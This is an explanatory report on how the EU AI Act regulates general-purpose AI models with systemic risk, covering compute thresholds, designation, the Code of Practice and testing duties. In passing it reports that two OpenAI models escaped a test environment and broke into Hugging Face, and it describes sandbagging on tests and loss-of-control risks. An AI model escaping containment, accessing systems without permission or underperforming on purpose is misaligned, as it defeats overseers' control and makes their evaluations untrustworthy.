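# The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable AI models, and proposals to tighten them after a catastrophic misuse

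## How the AI Act is built and where general-purpose models fit

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of its text covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Among model providers, those whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act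 presumes that a model is in or near that class once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.

The kind of law the Act is greatly affects how well those duties would work against someone determined to use a model for mass harm, and what the EU might add to them afterwards.

### A regulation and the three institutions behind it

The Act is a regulation, a binding EU law that applies in full in every member country. A directive instead sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it, as the European Union's *Types of legislation* explains. Providers therefore face the same text throughout the EU, and anyone who wants stricter wording has to get it changed for the whole Union.

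Three institutions make such laws. The European Union's *How EU policy is decided* describes the European Commission as representing the interests of the EU as a whole, the European Parliament as representing its citizens, and the Council of the European Union as representing the national governments. The Commission writes the first draft. Parliament and the Council can ask for a draft but with few exceptions cannot propose one themselves, and the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Parliament and the Council then each amend the draft, which becomes law only if both adopt the same text. If the Commission rejects an amendment, the Council can overrule it only unanimously. The Commission can also withdraw the whole proposal if it thinks the changes go too far.

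Much of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, informal meetings where representatives of all three institutions look for a compromise. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws under this procedure pass at the first reading or the start of the second. They can still take a long time to pass, because the first reading has no time limit.

The Commission also supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent regulator. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

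### Why the Act resembles product-safety law

The drafters modelled the Act on the EU's rules for products such as machinery, partly for legal reasons. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the single market. Article 1 of the Act accordingly begins with the functioning of the internal market before turning to health, safety and fundamental rights. Convenience probably mattered too, since the EU already had a working scheme for checking products.

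Under that scheme, a manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements before selling it, sometimes with the help of an outside testing body. This step is called the conformity assessment. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU. After that, market surveillance authorities oversee the manufacturer and can order the product off the market. Technical standards spell out the requirements in detail, and a manufacturer that follows them is legally presumed to have complied.

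The Act applies nearly all of this to high-risk AI systems, but much less of it to general-purpose models. Its definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the current wording set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. There are also no standards for models, and the European Parliamentary Research Service found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can use to show they meet their duties, though it does not bring the same legal presumption as standards would.

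Like product law, the Act's rules for models centre on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. Duties begin at that point, wherever the provider is based, so an American company that offers its model to European customers is covered just as a French one is. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release.

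Another concept from product law, "intended purpose", fits general-purpose models less well. It means the use the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions and sales material. For a program that sorts CVs, this use is easy to state, and the risk follows from it. But the provider of a large language model can say very little about what its customers will do with it.

### Categories for systems, a separate chapter for models

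The Act sorts AI systems mostly by use, and its top tier consists of practices it prohibits outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, AI "nudification" tools and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

High-risk systems come next, below these, and companies may sell them if they meet a long list of requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because the Act lists its use as sensitive, as with scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan.

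A third group of systems faces only transparency requirements. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act imposes little or nothing on the remaining systems, which the Commission believes are the majority.

None of these categories is about models as such. ChatGPT illustrates the difference between a model and a system. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, the system was a website where people typed questions and read answers, and the model was GPT-3.5, the trained network that produced the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* reproduces the Act's explanation, from one of the non-binding paragraphs that precede its articles: a model is an essential component of a system but needs something more, such as a user interface, to become one.

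Suppose a recruitment firm licenses a large language model and builds it into a tool that ranks applicants. The tool is a high-risk system, and the recruitment firm is its provider. The company that trained the model has its own obligations under the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, and these would be the same if its customers built only low-risk tools such as recipe finders. When one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, both sets of rules apply to it.

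AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are a little harder to classify. The law does not define them, so the European Commission's AI Act help desk says only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system.

### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, called this a significant hole in the draft and thought it fortunate that ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still deliberating. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of tools like ChatGPT surprised EU legislators in 2023.

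Some regulation of general-purpose AI was on its way even without ChatGPT. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and its text already contained duties for "general purpose AI systems". That idea had come out of earlier talks about companies whose software ends up inside other companies' products. ChatGPT seems to have changed the target of the rules. In its position of 14 June 2023, Parliament went a step further up the supply chain and put duties on the model itself, which it called a "foundation model". The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which roughly combines the Council's "general purpose" with Parliament's "model".

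On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach, and negotiations stalled. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* reports that the Council preferred to have developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators resolved the dispute with a tiered scheme that applied the stricter regime only to the models of highest impact. The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023 and settled the rules for models within its first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, which judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. That is a fair description of the binding duties, but the tiers were a real concession, and the Code of Practice retains some of the three governments' idea of self-regulation.

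The negotiators reached their overall deal on 9 December. According to a chronology by European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July.

Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* takes this history as evidence that EU lawmaking can adapt to a technological shock. It did adapt, but the timing was lucky because ChatGPT arrived while the text was still a draft. The Act is now law, and reopening a law is much harder than rewriting a draft.

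### When the duties on models apply

The dates for models differ from those for systems. The first two dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The third comes from Article 111 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Date | What it means for general-purpose AI models |
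|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin. A model that reaches the EU market on or after this date has to comply from its release. |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins. The Commission can investigate providers and fine them. |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. |

For the year between the first two dates, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The last row has limited importance because it covers only models from before August 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced theirs, in most cases several times.

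The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes only one paragraph of the chapter on these models, the one on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

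### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about the most capable models worry about at least two different things, and arguments for stricter rules often run them together.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, people have used AI tools to make sexual deepfakes, which are intimate images of real, identifiable people, without their consent. This misuse has already led to a new prohibition in the Act. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the widespread use of such tools as a reason for the prohibition.

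Loss of control is harm that no person intends, caused by a model acting against or beyond its operators' intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the models as acting autonomously.

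Misuse and loss of control differ in a person's intent, though the damage can look identical. It is misuse when a criminal directs a model to break into a company's servers, and loss of control when a model does so during a test that its developers meant to keep inside the laboratory. The Commission's list of systemic risks covers both. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the list as naming "loss of control" separately from "cyber offence" and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

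The remedies for misuse and for a model leaving its test environment overlap only in part. A provider can limit misuse by training its model to refuse dangerous requests and by watching for customers who keep making them. Those measures do little to keep a model inside its test environment, which requires better containment and closer monitoring of the model itself. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore decent evidence of how well such models can hack, but rather weak evidence of what a terrorist would manage to do with one.

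Catastrophic misuse, meaning misuse that causes mass casualties or comparable damage to society, has not happened anywhere. The deepfakes were misuse and seriously harmed their victims, but they were not catastrophic in this sense, and the Hugging Face break-in was not misuse.

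## Which models count as posing systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). A more specialised model cannot qualify, however dangerous it is. A general-purpose model qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to them.

### When a model is general-purpose

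Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It contains no numbers, and the Act does not specify how much generality is "significant".

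In July 2025, the European Commission tried to make this easier to apply. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, takes roughly that much computation, and one of the Act's recitals treats models with at least that many parameters as general. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10²², as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models behind the draft figure were non-commercial research projects and so unrepresentative.

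The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is only an indicator. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, and the Commission says the same of models that only play chess or forecast the weather. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

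The guidelines do not seem to have changed in substance since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives April and July 2026 as dates for guidelines on these models, but it describes the same content as the 2025 text, with the indicator still at 10²³.

### What "systemic risk" means, and the two routes into the class

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three features. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products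 that companies build on it.

Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Few companies could say with confidence whether their model matches the most advanced ones, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts details of an EU law without a new law.

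### Working out the compute

For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads in training. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

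A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, which the European Commission assumes in its examples, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) estimated that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros.

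Besides the main training run, providers must count towards the threshold the compute they spend on fine-tuning (further training for particular skills or behaviour) and on generating training data that they keep private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model spends another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in these ways, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and that model also exceeds the threshold. Compute spent on safety tests and failed experiments does not count.

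Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. If a provider's good-faith estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could therefore be nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will. Companies allocate computing power before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. In principle, the AI Office should learn about a large model well before anyone can use it.

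The provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is probably that benchmark results show the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk from then on, though the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission disagrees, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition.

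### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used for training (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. A recital adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. None of these is decisive by itself, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion.

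The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, lets a provider request a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and only for new reasons. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. No official list seems to have appeared as of early December 2026, so outsiders have to use public estimates of compute to infer which models would be on it.

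### Whether capabilities are enough

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that a model belongs to the class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Article 51 reads as if matching the most advanced models were enough. The paper points out that the Act defines systemic risk separately, and that if capabilities were enough, a frontier model with near-perfect guardrails would count even though it posed no such risk.

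The Act's wording mostly contradicts their reading. A model belongs to the class if it meets "any" of the conditions in Article 51, and under Recital 111 a model counts as presenting systemic risks "if it has high-impact capabilities". The rebuttal procedure gives their reading some support, because a provider could hardly argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk if capability settled the question. The European Commission accepts that such arguments are possible but rules out any that rest on safeguards. It sees safeguards as the provider's way of managing a risk the model still poses, so the model with near-perfect guardrails would stay in the class.

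In practice, the disagreement is largely about who has to prove whether a model poses systemic risk. On the Commission's reading, the systemic-risk rules cover a model because of its capabilities or compute, and the provider has to show that the risk is absent. If systemic risk were a separate condition, the Commission might have to prove it before the rules applied. That would be awkward for a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse, because the best evidence that a model can help with an attack comes from an attack that has already happened.

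It is also unclear what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. If it means that only the most advanced models pose that type of risk, very little qualifies, since older models can also help with hacking or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the phrase must cover any risk that the most advanced models make significantly greater. A model would then pose a systemic risk if it gave would-be bomb-makers much more help than its predecessors did, but not if it gave about the same help, even if that help was already dangerous.

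Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to treat large-scale harm as systemic only when it comes from the newest models. Image models well behind the frontier have produced sexual deepfakes. They also object that a model can drop out of the class because better ones appear, even if the model and its uses haven't changed. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time.

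### A biology model that seems to escape

ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which helps researchers design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an online service that filters requests for safety.

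Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They want the Act's heaviest duties to apply to ESM3, but conclude that these duties currently do not, because they cover only general-purpose models. ESM3 does not read or write human language, so it does not meet the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" as an example of what the category excludes.

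The arguments that ESM3 is covered are decent but open to challenge. The guidelines allow for exceptions, and Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as general. Even the smallest ESM3 is big enough. However, the recital is not binding, and a court could reasonably say that designing many kinds of protein is still one kind of work. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had biology in mind. But the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and the phrase fits a language model that also handles DNA at least as well as it fits ESM3.

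The paper also overstates the compute used to train the free version. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to this model, the smallest, and conclude that it passes the 10²³ mark. By the usual formula, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, if its developers went through the data a little more than twice. The version anyone can download is therefore probably well below 10²³ and fails the indicator on compute as well as on language, which widens the gap the paper describes.

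It is less clear how much the gap matters. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are their own judgements, not experimental results, and they cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world danger. Obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work remain hard with or without ESM3. But the Commission could close the gap fairly easily, without a new law. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that it interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, ideally also dropping the language requirement from its guidelines. They also mention amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods.

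### A small model distilled from a large one

Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can be far more capable than you would expect from its own training compute, so a threshold based on that compute could miss it.

Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A trillion of those tokens are private data generated by a teacher model with 500 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing this data adds about 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the 10²⁵ threshold. Training the teacher may have used many times the threshold, but the European Commission lets the provider leave that compute out of the total.

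It is less clear how the rules apply when one company makes both a large model and a smaller one distilled from it. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models. The smaller model might therefore be classified the same way as the large one.

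A student model that really matches the best models has high-impact capabilities regardless of its compute. But the guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission only on the basis of compute, either the total or the amount used to modify someone else's model, so the Commission would have to discover such a student itself. More often, a student will be somewhat worse than its teacher. It could then be as dangerous as the leading models of a year or two earlier without being among "the most advanced" today.

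### Open-weight models and those who modify them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Act excuses many such models from some paperwork if the provider does not charge for access and the licence is free and open-source, which excludes licences for non-commercial use only. Systemic-risk models get none of these exemptions, so an open-weight model above 10²⁵ FLOP is subject to the same duties as a closed one. Recital 112 says early notification is especially important for open-weight models because the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out once a model is public.

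The European Commission considers someone who modifies a general-purpose model to be the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, so is the new one, and its provider takes on the full set of duties. If the original training compute is unknown and cannot be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

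Very few people who modify a model will reach that threshold. For the 120-billion-parameter model above, a third of the training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests would take about 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare ordinary developers, and for most of them it is sensible. But the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of how much more dangerous it makes the model. This gap matters less for criminals, who would ignore the duties anyway, than for people who openly publish versions without safeguards for others to download. They could argue that the change in systemic risk is significant only if someone has measured it.

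If a developer clearly excludes use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider.

### Whether compute is a good test

The best argument for using compute is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, according to Recital 111. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, which a company can estimate without choosing among benchmarks. Experts who disagree about whether a model is "among the most advanced" should still get similar counts of its training operations.

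As training methods improve, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can outperform older models trained with more. Hacker and colleagues cite advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as one reason the threshold was in doubt almost from the start. They add that the threshold can miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure while catching a large one that hardly anyone uses. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for other criteria. In October 2025, its Joint Research Centre published six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

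One alternative is to count users. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, reserving its strictest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That makes sense for harms that grow with an audience, such as disinformation, but it would work badly for catastrophic misuse, because a single user may be enough to cause it.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was meant to work alongside two other mechanisms. The provider of a model that meets the threshold but is no longer near the frontier can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate an efficient but dangerous model that falls below it. Rebuttal should work reasonably well, because the provider has both the evidence and a motive to present it. Designation is much less dependable. The Commission has to designate models one at a time, and someone first has to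 notice each model and assemble a case that would survive a challenge. The provider has good reason to keep quiet. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have copies before it is designated.

The Act could still reasonably use a numerical threshold. Even Hacker and colleagues accept a compute threshold as a legitimate way to spare small companies and concentrate enforcement, if the law presents it as a policy choice and not as a measure of which models are dangerous. They would also consider benchmark scores, release dates or the size of the provider. Combining compute with a few tests of dangerous capabilities would probably catch more of the dangerous models, but the tests would bring back some of the delay and argument that compute avoids.

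## What providers of systemic-risk models must do

A company whose model is in the systemic-risk class has all the duties of the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, plus four more that the Act sets out in one short paragraph. Almost all the practical detail comes from the Code of Practice, which no company has to sign.

### What every provider owes

Articles 53 and 54, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content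 it used for training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing the model. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If the provider seems to be breaking the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Providers of free and open-source models don't need the technical documentation, the information for other companies or the representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) reveals little about the data used to train it. These exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models, so a developer that has released several open models without documentation must produce the full set for its first systemic-risk model.

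### The four extra duties

The first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. A recital adds that evaluation should happen particularly before the first release, and that testers can come from inside or outside the company. "Standardised" and "state of the art" are slightly at odds, because the newest tests are usually not yet standardised. No EU standards for models exist, so "state of the art" probably matters more for now.

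The second duty is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it. This is the broadest and vaguest of the four duties. A company that reduces a risk from very high to high has mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Act does not specify whether that is enough.

Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines, which start when the provider learns of its model's involvement. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Updates are due at least every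 four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the provider resolving the incident. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. It is harder to determine which events count as serious incidents, particularly when they happen during testing.

The last duty is to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The recitals mention theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases. Theft of the weights would undo much of the work under the second duty, because many safeguards against misuse, such as filters and checks on customers' accounts, run on the provider's servers and would not apply to a stolen copy.

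### The legal standing of the Code, and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties in ten commitments. The chapter's chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would ever need it.

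Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A provider that does not use the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that meet harmonised standards, and the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Commentators often give the Code more weight than this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and Hacker and colleagues, for example, both say that complying with it brings the presumption. The lack of a presumption probably matters little while the AI Office is happy with the Code, but it could become important after a disaster, because a signatory that had followed every step and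 still released a dangerous model could not be sure that the Code would protect it.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code may not gain much freedom. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose. The AI Office is therefore likely to compare a non-signatory's practices with the Code, and the company has the extra work of explaining why its own approach is as good.

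The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Several of the others are small firms that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the best-known company to refuse. It announced its decision before the first list of signatories appeared, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. In September 2026 it was still not on the list, and neither were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of some of the strongest open-weight models. All of these companies have the same duties under the Act as the signatories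 for any model they place on the EU market.

### The framework and the risks it has to cover

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide policy that sets out when the company will test its models, what results would require stronger safeguards, and who is responsible for what. The company must also state in the framework whether anyone outside it, such as a government, has any influence over decisions to release a model. It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that its staff are not following it.

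Every signatory has to assess four specified risks for each of its models:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where the model makes an attack with such weapons much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Accidents count too.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, where the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
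- Harmful manipulation, where the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. It must then look for any other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code gives a long list of examples to consider, including discrimination, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The company decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its own model, but it must treat the first four as systemic risks.

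Hacker and colleagues object that the four specified risks barely cover fundamental rights, which appear only briefly under manipulation. They describe considerable tension during the drafting between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for harms already affecting vulnerable groups. The first group seems to have got most of what it wanted. The objection is reasonable for the Code as a whole but weaker for catastrophic misuse, because the risks that could kill the most people are among those that no signatory can leave out.

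### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

The framework must divide each of the four specified risks into tiers, defined by levels of capability that the company can measure. At least one tier must be above any level the model has reached. The Code does not specify what the tiers should be.

In a hypothetical example, a company might define three risk tiers for biological weapons. In the first, the model is no more useful than a search engine. In the second, it saves a trained biologist considerable time. In the third, it enables a person with no laboratory training to complete steps they otherwise couldn't. The framework would describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will build a model that reaches the next one. Another company could define the tiers differently, or decide that a model in the second tier is already too dangerous to release without strict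 controls.

The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why using them that way keeps the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities, people can get around safeguards, and capabilities can improve after testing. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a number. It also lets the company estimate the risk itself fairly loosely, using a word such as "moderate" instead of a probability distribution.

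Under the Code, a signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, and it may proceed only if it finds that they are. If it finds that they aren't, or expects that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

### Testing by the company and by outsiders

The rules on testing are among the most detailed in the chapter. Testers have to work at least as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as the people who might realistically misuse the model, which can mean giving it extra tools, more computing time or further training. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test. The Code suggests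 allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Standard sets of test questions, known as benchmarks, would not be enough. *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025) analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research, all of which the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The study did not cover the tests that companies design for themselves. The Code names several other methods, such as human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The result is a good reason to distrust a company that reports only benchmark scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the leading companies test for loss of control in other ways.

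With two exceptions, independent external evaluators must also test the model. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control their conclusions.

One exemption from outside testing covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, so that companies do not have to commission new tests for every small variant. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased. The reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as one if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

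The other exception is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without outside testing, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This looks generous, because the company itself judges who is qualified. The AI Office has worked on this problem by holding a workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on.

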